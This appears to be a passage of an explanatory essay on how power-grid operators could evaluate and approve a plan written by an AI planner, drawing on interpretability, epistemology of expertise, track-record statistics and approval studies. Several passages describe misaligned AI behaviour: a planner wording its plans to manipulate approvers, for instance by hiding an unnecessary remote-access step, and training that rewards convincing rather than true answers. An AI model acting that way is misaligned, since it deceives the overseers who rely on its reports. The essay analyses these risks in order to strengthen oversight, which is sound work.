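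*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether the tool just rewrites the text that the model is reading. Three models with different secret words read the same text, and the tool gave three different answers, so it must have used something inside the models.

These translations are still explanations written by an AI system. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training rewards a description for identifying the right activation, whether or not the description is true. Similarly, control-room staff might call one breaker "the slow one", and a new colleague would learn which breaker they meant even if it opened as fast as the others. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* that tools of this kind can give incomplete or invented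 descriptions.

Changing the activation gives stronger evidence. In one test, the tool's description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into numbers, and used the difference to adjust the model's state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests link the state to the model's behaviour, but argue that they don't show whether the state is a belief, an intention or something else.

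Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that his team now works more on monitoring activations because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. People who read only the written reasoning may therefore miss more. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

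The grid operators would probably have to ask the planner's developer to run such a tool, since outsiders rarely have access to a leading model's activations. If the translation mentioned the eastern line disconnecting on windy nights, they could run the new software in the simulator with low demand and high wind to see whether the line disconnects, since the translation alone wouldn't be proof.

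## Can operators judge the adviser when they cannot judge the argument?

A translation of the planner's internal state gives the operators one more thing to interpret. They could instead ask whether the planner deserves their trust, as patients do with doctors. A patient who can't follow a diagnosis may still accept it because the doctor has treated the family well for years. Philosophers disagree about how reasonable such trust can be when the patient knows no medicine.

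### Telling a doctor from a pretender

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates imagines a wise man who understands what knowledge is but has never studied medicine. If he meets someone who claims to be a doctor, he may be able to tell that the person knows something. But to find out whether it is medicine, he has to ask about health and disease, and only another doctor could judge the answers. A consultant who is good at spotting weak arguments but has never studied power grids would have the same trouble judging the planner.

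Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people can reasonably believe something they have no evidence for if they have good reasons to think that somebody else has the evidence. To show that even experts depend on others in this way, he described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was worked out. He reasoned that if trusting others were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

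Hardwig thought laypeople could expose only the more obvious quacks. They can ask other experts about an expert, but then they depend on those experts too. In a 1991 paper he called this kind of trust "at least partially blind." He also held that a layperson may raise an objection but must let the expert decide whether it is good. By that rule, the grid operators could ask whether snow on the road to Hillcrest was a problem, but if the planner said no, they would have to accept the answer.

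He made an exception for laypeople who have reason to think the expert is biased or lying. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments. The operators can't test most of the planner's arguments, so they have more reason than a control theorist to ask what the planner's training rewarded.

### What a novice can find out

Goldman (2001) replied in *Experts* that a novice's trust need not be blind. In his example, someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a stranger describe the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the stranger is wearing a blindfold, which they can recognise as a problem without knowing anything about cars.

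The operators can also check whether the planner looked at the evidence it claims to have used. According to its explanation, the planner chose Northside after comparing the load records of all 40 substations. If a log of its work shows that it opened only 12 of those records, the operators know it didn't make that comparison, although they still don't know whether Northside is a bad choice.

Goldman asks whether novices can be justified in trusting one expert over another. He calls a statement *esoteric* if only experts can tell whether it is true and *exoteric* if novices can too. The planner's claim that the grid stays stable with late measurements is esoteric for the operators, and its claim that Northside has the lowest winter demand is exoteric. An expert's argument usually contains many esoteric statements. Novices also have trouble judging how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion,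 even when they understand the evidence.

A statement can change from esoteric to exoteric. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Most people today could only guess whether it is right, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check by looking up. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can conclude that the astronomer knows something they don't. This partly answers Socrates, because a patient's family can see that a fever has gone even if they can't judge the doctor's reasons for the treatment.

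### Four kinds of evidence about a planner

Past record is one of five sources of evidence that Goldman lists for a novice choosing between two human experts. The others are how well the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, how third parties rate them, and what interests or biases they have. Operators with a single AI planner have no rival to compare it with, and some of these sources become much weaker.

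**Performance in argument.** Goldman suggests that if one expert answers every objection and the other can answer none, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't judge the answers. If the planner has no rival, the operators can only watch it answer their own questions or a reviewer's. Goldman gives a little weight to quick, smooth replies but warns that a coached witness can produce them too. An AI planner is likely to reply quickly and smoothly whether or not its plan is sound, so these qualities have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, doubts that performance in argument deserves much weight, because a quack may do as well as an expert or better.

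Agreement among advisers does not always add evidence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so counting them adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. A follower who repeats the guru's opinions 80 percent of the time also adds nothing if he is equally likely to repeat true and false ones. Asking the planner the same question ten times could be much like polling the followers, and different AI systems can also share errors. Goldman thinks agreement does count when the second adviser has gathered separate evidence or has tested the first adviser's reasons against objections the first never considered.

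**Ratings by third parties.** Ratings of a person include degrees and licences, and the nearest equivalents for an AI planner are benchmark scores and reports from outside evaluators. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider basic. A high score on an engineering exam is therefore better evidence about textbook problems than about groups of grid states that no engineer has named. The operators could ask whether the evaluator tested this version of the planner, whether the tests involved power grids, and who paid for them.

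**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports on research sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent for research sponsored by drug companies. If both groups studied equally good drugs and the non-profit reports were always right, then for every 38 bad drugs, the company reports criticised 5 and failed to criticise the other 33. A company report without an unfavourable conclusion would then have a likelihood ratio of 38 ÷ 33, or about 1.15. The ratio would be higher if the companies had sponsored research on better drugs.

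A planner has no salary or shares, but training on approval can bias it much as a financial interest would, and its developer has a product to sell. Anyone can look up who sponsored a drug trial, but the operators would have to ask the developer what the training rewarded. Wentworth's *What Money Cannot Buy* suggests looking for advisers who will suffer if they are wrong. The planner doesn't meet this test, because if its plan causes a blackout, everyone in the region, including the operators, will lose power without any harm to the planner.

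### What 300 successful plans show

Goldman thinks an adviser's past record may be a novice's best source of evidence. Suppose the planner has written 300 plans for various power companies and none has failed. If 1 percent of its plans were flawed and the flaws always came to light, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. So this record would be quite surprising if the failure rate were 1 percent or more.

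In general, if a share *p* of plans fails, the chance that *n* plans all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open, called the 95 percent upper bound. For all but short records,

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Successes with no failure | 3 ÷ *n* | Exact upper bound |
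|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A record of 300 successes supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the record can't establish that. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 percent. How low the bound needs to be depends on how much harm a failed plan could do.

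If the operators could assume that the new plan was like the other 300, a record like this would let them start at odds of 99 to 1 or better, instead of 4 to 1, before reading the plan.

The operators also need to know that somebody would have noticed the failures. Suppose a flawed plan has only a 30 percent chance of causing visible trouble in its first year, and all 300 plans are a year old. The record then shows that fewer than 1 percent of plans are visibly flawed, so up to 3.3 percent could have flaws, visible or not. If only one flawed plan in a hundred caused visible trouble in its first year, perhaps because the flaws mattered only in a severe ice storm, the record would put no useful limit on the share of flawed plans.

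The list must also be complete. A developer that left out the failures could give almost any planner a clean record, just as Sol could report a good score by repeating its training runs.

### When the next plan is different

The calculation assumes that the new plan is of the same kind as the 300 old ones. That may be false even if every earlier success was real. Suppose 290 of the old plans were maintenance schedules and ten replaced a grid's control software. If the operators count only those ten, the upper bound rises from 1 percent to 26 percent. If the developer has updated the planner since the last of them, even those ten may be evidence about a different system.

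Counting every plan makes the record longer but less relevant, so somebody has to decide which plans to include. The operators may not be able to decide alone. A maintenance schedule and a control system could depend on the same model of how power flows, and if they do, 290 good schedules would be informative about the new plan. Telling whether they share a model would require a fair amount of knowledge about power grids.

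A track record is hardest to extend from tasks that people can check to tasks they can't. Developers can reward correct answers when they know which answers are correct. On other questions they may have to reward answers that look correct, so the same planner could have learned to give correct answers about breaker times but merely convincing ones about rare storms. The direct translator and the human simulator from Christiano and colleagues' work would have identical records on every question that people could check.

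Astronomers' records have less of this problem, because an eclipse in 2130 involves the same motions as one next year, and people can check each prediction when its day comes. Some claims in the grid plan can be checked the same way. Before the trial at Northside, the operators could ask the planner to predict the voltage there for each of the 168 hours of the first week, lock the predictions away, and compare them with the meter readings later. They should also test a simple guess, such as the previous week's readings, because the voltage may change so little that anyone could predict it.

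Good predictions would be evidence that the planner models ordinary weeks at Northside well. The company could hire a control theorist to check a random sample of the esoteric claims, as in the spot checks on the 1,000 requirements. The operators would then rely on the control theorist, as Hardwig would point out.

### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's five sources don't help novices in the way Goldman intended. People do use these sources, and Levy thinks they are the right ones, but using them well takes expertise or trust that is already well placed.

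He sees a problem with each of them. A well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert who isn't skilled at debate. Agreement among experts counts only if they are independent enough, but scientists have to rely on each other constantly, and only someone who knows the field can judge how much reliance is too much. People who deny climate change point out that climate scientists depend on grants, and a novice can't easily show why an oil company's money is more corrupting. To use third-party ratings, a novice has to decide which third parties to trust.

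Past records can also be hard to interpret. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but that doesn't show the old ones needed replacing. To find out whether a mechanic recommends too many repairs, the driver would need to compare many cars and driving styles.

Levy concludes that people use the five signs to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its professors, and someone who trusts a misleading television channel will trust the experts it invites. Both may check credentials with equal care. He thinks a novice who tries to settle such a dispute is at least as unreliable as an expert who makes confident judgements in somebody else's field.

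The objection is less persuasive for claims that operators can check by observation. An operator who compares 168 predicted voltages with meter readings has to trust the meter, but that trust doesn't depend on the planner or on anyone who vouches for the planner. Levy accepts that some records are easy to read, but he argues that disputes with readable records don't last because people have already used the records to settle them. That may be a fair account of the climate change dispute, but the grid operators have a new adviser whose record they haven't yet examined. They can also order new tests.

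Levy's objection is much stronger when the operators have to decide what a record is relevant to. Suppose the planner requires a second communications line to every substation, and the grid runs perfectly for a year. Like the driver with new brakes, the operators won't know whether they needed the second line. They also can't tell from the planner's good voltage predictions in a mild week whether its predictions will be accurate in an ice storm.

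Levy's advice for questions like these is to trust well, which he admits may not be very useful. A power company may be able to follow it better than most people. If one of its engineers has correctly diagnosed faults for 20 years, her colleagues have good reason to trust her judgement of whether maintenance schedules are relevant to control software. They would be extending trust from her, as Levy describes, but they would have seen her record for themselves.

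Grundmann instead thinks laypeople should start by trusting science as an institution, because at its best it selects its members through training, open competition and criticism. They should then follow the view that most of those members share. They should stop trusting the institution if they learn that it no longer works properly, as happened with Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko. No comparable institution selects AI planners. Developers choose which systems to release, and the outside evaluators are few and new.

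### What money can't buy

Wentworth's *What Money Cannot Buy* argues that even a rich company can't solve this problem by hiring the best adviser available in any field where outsiders can't judge performance and many people claim to be experts. In 1774, during a wave of smallpox, an English farmer named Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and two children with cowpox, a mild disease that dairy farmers knew gave protection. None of the three ever caught smallpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that May. The essay argues that even a large reward would not have saved him, because he couldn't have told Jesty from all the people selling useless cures, and his doctors would probably have warned him against Jesty.

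The king could have got part of the answer by paying clerks to count smallpox cases among people who had caught cowpox and people who hadn't. The clerks would have needed very little medical knowledge. But someone would first have had to pick cowpox out of all the supposed remedies, and the count would have required at least one outbreak. Wentworth also recommends running trials and learning something about the field, and thinks comparing rival experts is often easier than working everything out alone.

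In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth applies the argument to AI. He starts with a comedy video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them drawn in green ink. The expert can't make her see that this is impossible. In Wentworth's view, the client's lack of understanding is the main obstacle whenever people hand over mental work they couldn't do themselves, and a better AI system doesn't remove it. A client who doesn't understand the work may not notice when it goes wrong, and then can't learn from the failure and try again.

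A reviewer commenting on the post objects that checking is often easier than making, so even a fairly ignorant client can benefit from an expert's work, as the operators do with the weekend schedule. Wentworth's argument applies better to the list of 1,000 requirements, because a perfect planner would deliver the wrong things if the company asked for them. He expects even incomplete knowledge to help, which suggests that the operators should learn some control theory if they will be reviewing more plans.

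### Should people defer to an AI system?

Philosophers call someone an *epistemic authority* when others should accept their judgement on a subject instead of forming their own. Grundmann argues that people who recognise an authority should set aside all their own reasons about the question. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks people should instead treat experts as advisers, whose word counts heavily but still has to be weighed against everything else a person knows.

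Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be an authority. In "Experts or Authorities?" (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argued that it couldn't, however accurate its predictions, because it lacks the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They did think that a person who uses such a system well can form a joint authority with it. Rico Hauswald took the other side in "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" (2025). He challenged the common assumption that an authority must hold beliefs and deliberately pass them on, which seems to rule out a machine that has neither beliefs nor intentions.

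Grundmann wasn't writing about AI, but his example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan bears on this dispute. Ramanujan found many correct results without having proofs of them. Grundmann considers him an expert who lacked understanding, and thinks laypeople should have deferred to him because he was so reliable. If that is right, a planner's lack of understanding wouldn't disqualify it.

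His other example is Max, who knows no mathematics but can get the answer to any question from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's answers are nearly always true, yet Grundmann denies that he is an expert, because he can't reason from mathematical evidence himself. An AI system that only repeated what experts had written would be like Max, and couldn't help with a problem that its sources hadn't solved. The system that settled the invariant subspace problem did more than repeat its sources, but the grid operators can't easily tell which parts of their plan came from reasoning and which from repetition.

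Operators have strong reason to defer to an adviser that is much more reliable than they are. Suppose the planner answers 99 percent of yes-or-no questions about grid stability correctly, an operator answers 60 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the planner is right 98.5 percent of the time, so overruling it would usually make things worse. But if the planner is right only half the time on some other kind of question, the operator is right in 60 percent of their disagreements. To know which case they are in, operators need the planner's track record on the kind of question at hand.

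Grundmann's own account also limits deference to cases where a layperson recognises that the expert is competent, reasons better about the question and has considered more of the evidence. The operators might reasonably accept the planner's assessment of how the grid responds to late measurements, but they shouldn't accept its assessment that January is a good month for the switchover if its evidence didn't include the records of when snow closed the road to Hillcrest.

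## When is it reasonable to approve, and what should operators ask for first?

However carefully the operators judge the planner, there will still be some chance that its plan is flawed. Whether they should accept that risk depends on how much they would gain from a sound plan and how much harm a flawed one would do.

### How sure the operators need to be

Let G be the gain from approving a sound plan and L the loss from approving a flawed one, both measured against rejecting it. If p is the probability of a flaw, approval gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. On average, approving beats rejecting when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so the rule is

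approve when p < G ÷ (G + L)

In terms of odds, the odds that the plan is sound must be better than L to G.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed the same rule for medicine in 1975. In the version used in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the harm of treating someone who isn't. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

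Suppose a sound grid plan is worth $10 million more than keeping the old software. If a flaw would at worst cause a weekend of local outages costing $20 million, L is twice G, and the operators should approve the plan if the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 3. If a flaw would black out the region for a week in winter, costing $10 billion, L is 1,000 times G, and the chance must be below 1 in 1,001.

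| Evidence so far | Odds that the plan is sound | If L is 2 × G | If L is 1,000 × G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | Approve | Reject |
| Weekend trial fails | 4 to 7 | Reject | Reject |
| Weekend trial passes | 12 to 1 | Approve | Reject |
| Trial and 59 random checks all pass | About 240 to 1 | Approve | Reject |

A weekend trial at one substation is enough to decide whether to approve the plan if only $20 million is at stake, but all of this evidence together is not enough for a $10 billion risk, even if the trial and the random checks are independent.

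More checks of the same kind may not close the gap, because they can all miss the same flaws, just as AI reviewers can. If one flawed plan in 50 gets past every check the operators can run, their odds that the plan is sound can never rise above 200 to 1.

### What rejection and delay cost

Rejecting a plan can be dangerous too. The $10 million figure leaves out the risk that the old software will fail. If the old software has a 1 percent chance of causing the same $10 billion blackout before the company can replace it some other way, keeping it costs $100 million on average. Compared with rejection, a sound plan that removes this risk gains $110 million, and a flawed one loses $9.9 billion. L is now only 90 times G, so odds of 240 to 1 would be enough to justify approval.

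Asking for more evidence delays the benefits of a sound plan. In the $20 million case, approving at once gains the company $4 million on average. If the operators run the weekend trial first and approve only if the plan passes, the company gains $6 million on average, so the trial is worth running if it costs less than $2 million, including the cost of delay. In the $10 billion case, the trial by itself is worth nothing, because the operators would reject the plan whether it passed or failed.

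### Asking for a way back

The operators can also reduce the loss a flawed plan would cause. If staff can restore the old software at any substation within ten minutes, most flaws will cause a short outage instead of a winter blackout. If restoring it works 99 times out of 100 and limits the loss to $20 million, and the full $10 billion is lost the other time, the average loss from a flawed plan is about $120 million, or 12 times G. The operators then need odds of about 12 to 1, which they have after a successful weekend trial.

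Operators should therefore ask for a way to undo the plan before they ask for another explanation. The most informative explanations in the experiment by Palod and colleagues would raise their odds from 4:1 to about 5.8:1. A reliable way to undo the plan lowers the odds they need for approval from 1,000:1 to 12:1.

The plan already spreads the switchover over three weekends, but the operators sign once for all three. They could approve Northside alone, then a few more substations, and decide again after each stage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar approach in some AI agent software, where an approval gate blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them.

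The company may be unable to reverse the plan when it needs to. A blackout may spread across the region in less than ten minutes, or the company may have scrapped the old equipment by the third stage. Rehearsing the reversal helps, but by the 3 ÷ *n* rule it would take about 300 successful rehearsals to show that it fails less than 1 percent of the time.

Approving a plan in stages can also hide a problem that depends on several stages together. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information people need to judge an AI agent's action may not be in the action itself. One stage of the grid plan might take a town's backup line out of service, and the next might move the main line to untested software. Each looks acceptable by itself, so before each stage the operators should check what state it would leave the whole grid in. Some faults, such as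 40 substations all requesting data in the same second, can't appear until the last stage.

### Trials and predictions that can fail

A trial is most useful when the operators can read the result themselves. They could feed live measurements to the new software for three months without letting it control anything, and compare its commands with those of the old software. Nobody loses power if the new software is wrong, and the planner can't repeat the trial until it gets a good result. Each difference gives the operators a specific question to ask, such as why the new software would have opened a certain breaker at 3 a.m.

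However, the new software would never have to respond to the effects of its own commands. There also might not be a storm in those three months, and when the two programs disagree, the old one may be wrong.

The operators can also ask the planner for predictions that would fail early if the plan were flawed. A forecast of ordinary voltages at Northside would probably come true either way. A better one might be how much power will flow through the eastern line two seconds after the operators disconnect another line in a test. If such predictions are correct for 90 percent of sound plans and only 10 percent of flawed ones, a correct prediction raises the odds that the plan is sound from 4:1 to 36:1, and a wrong one lowers them to 4:9.

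The operators have to estimate these percentages, and a control theorist could help them choose the test. They should decide beforehand which result would make them stop, because it is easy to excuse a near miss afterwards. A flaw unrelated to power flow, such as a mistake in the repair schedule, would not affect the prediction.

### A simpler plan instead of a simpler account

The retired engineer wrote that the software disconnects the eastern line only when demand is high, which is simpler than what the software actually does. The operators could instead ask for software that follows that rule. Her description would then be true, and they could test it.

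A simpler plan can be the better choice even if it performs worse. Suppose a flaw in either plan would cost $100 million. The original plan is worth $10 million if it is sound, and the operators put the odds that it is sound at 12 to 1, so approving it gains about $1.5 million on average. The simpler plan is worth $6 million if it is sound, but the operators can follow nearly all of it and put the chance of a flaw at 2 percent, so approving it gains about $3.9 million on average.

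Simplicity also reduced performance in OpenAI's experiment with school arithmetic, where the model trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems. Some tasks may have no simple plan that works. The planner could also make a plan look simple by moving the difficult part into a module with a harmless name, so operators should ask what every module does.

They also need to know that the finished software follows the plan they read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used AI agents to write software. Several judged the finished code by the quality of the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) mentions a product, Devin, that has one approval step for the plan and another for the finished code. The grid operators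 could also approve the plan and the finished software separately.

### Plans with only one attempt

These remedies work badly for a plan that nobody can try in part or undo. Suppose the planner proposes joining the region's grid to a neighbour's, with both companies changing over in the same second and no way to separate again for years. The operators can't approve only part of this plan. A simpler version might be easier to check, but they could try it only in a simulator, and if a prediction about the real grid was wrong, they would find out too late for it to help them.

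Operators would have to rely heavily on arguments, which can be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

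By one estimate, journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. If one in 100 of the planner's safety arguments is seriously flawed, and a fifth of the plans supported by those flawed arguments are unsound, the chance of approving an unsound plan is at least one in 500, however small the risk stated in the argument. That is twice the chance the operators could accept with $10 billion at stake. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses would help reduce it.

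*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) describes such a decision, the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets warned that cold weather could damage the seals. Their managers first recommended a delay, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. The shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. If losing a shuttle was 1,000 times as bad as a successful launch was good, launching would have been justified at the NASA managers' figure but not at the engineers'.

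The grid operators could protect themselves from such pressure by writing down G, L and the odds they require before they see the plan. They may then have to reject a plan that is very probably sound. For example, if L is 1,000 times G, approving a plan with odds of 200 to 1 in its favor would lose money on average, even though the plan has a 99.5 percent chance of being sound.

Price considers the objection that if tiny probabilities count, people could block almost anything by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. He accepts that the worry is reasonable and thinks the answer has to depend on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. The objection barely applies here, because a 1 in 200 chance of a winter blackout isn't tiny. The operators could also make a blackout less harmful, for example by giving every hospital a generator and stationing repair crews at the substations,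 and then recalculate L.

### Is presenting a plan already an act?

All of this assumes that a plan is harmless until someone approves it, which some writers on AI safety reject. A planner that can predict its readers well enough could choose words for their effect on people, just as it might choose commands for their effect on a robot. Operators who then follow the plan blindly are in effect part of the machinery that carries it out. For example, the plan might give a routine-sounding reason for the company to grant a contractor remote access to every substation.

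Others reply that this depends on how developers selected and trained the planner. Searching for plans that would keep the power on if people carried them out is different from searching for plans that would have some effect if people read them. If the planner scores its drafts only in a simulator that includes power lines and weather but no readers, persuasive wording doesn't improve the score.

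Training can still lead a system to write plans that influence their readers, though. Developers who reward any plan that sounds effective may get plans with unacceptable steps, but if they reward only the plans that people are happy to approve, they will favour plans that influence whoever reads them. If they notice a manipulative plan and train the system not to write others like it, they may be left with the kinds of manipulation they didn't notice.

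The reply is convincing if the planner works like the simulator search, but much less convincing if its training rewarded approval. So the operators should ask the developer whether people's approval counted towards the planner's score, and how the planner chose this draft over the others. They can also look for steps the plan doesn't need, such as the contractor's remote access.

### How people approve AI work today

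Most people who approve an AI system's work approve one small action at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can require the user's permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents. They seem to think harder about plans, although the figures don't show whether they reject the right ones.

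Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands overall, about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If they approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approve requests in general, they were about 1.1 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one.

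An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. In another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided on each request individually approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40 percent. That is much better than Anthropic's testers did, but it would still be poor protection for a power grid.

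Many requests give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent take every action without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a short script can look routine, but approving it permits everything in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should show whether the user could undo the action. It also warns that people who keep approving may be tired or in a hurry, so their approvals don't necessarily mean that they trust the agent more. For each stage of the grid plan, a useful request would list which customers could lose power and how long it would take to reverse the stage.

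Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight not only tires people but also "degrades the overseer." People who supervise an AI agent get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at noticing mistakes and approve more readily. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

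The argument is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. Research on older kinds of automation supports the claim that people lose skill, while Mitchell and colleagues describe the effect on training only as potential. The decline that Anthropic measured happened within single sessions, so it can't show whether people lose skill over months or years. Critics say that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works.

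Several of their remedies would suit the power company. Each operator could write down a verdict before seeing the planner's recommendation, and the company could choose operators who gain nothing from an approval. Engineers could regularly plan a small switchover without AI to keep in practice. Someone could also plant errors in the plan. If the operators caught only 6 out of 20, they would have a rough idea of how often they miss a flaw, at least when the flaw is familiar.

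### Requiring people to understand

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a stricter kind of approval in a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. AI systems would ask a person before doing anything consequential, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, not just click "OK". The system might have to teach the person the background first and then quiz them.

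Schulman thought that developers could start on this with current methods and that it would already help against fraud when an AI assistant spends its user's money. He also called it deeply flawed, because companies would want to drop the requirement when it slows them down, and regulators might use it to protect jobs from AI. His example was the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

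If the planner teaches the operators about the grid plan and also writes the quiz, a perfect score shows only that they have learned its account. They could correctly answer that the eastern line disconnects when demand is high without ever hearing what happens on windy spring nights. A control theorist who had read the relevant chapters could set better questions. Requiring people to understand the plan could also block some reasonable approvals, since a proof checker may give operators excellent evidence for a claim whose proof none of them can follow.

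European law asks for something less demanding. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems while they are in use. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
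- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

Nothing on this list requires an overseer to follow the reasoning behind a particular plan. Knowing about overreliance may not prevent it, since the students whom Salzmann and colleagues warned about the easiness effect were just as susceptible to it.

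These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives a date of 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Annex III includes AI safety components in electricity supply, but it may not cover a planner that only writes the control software. If so, the power company would have to set its own approval rules.
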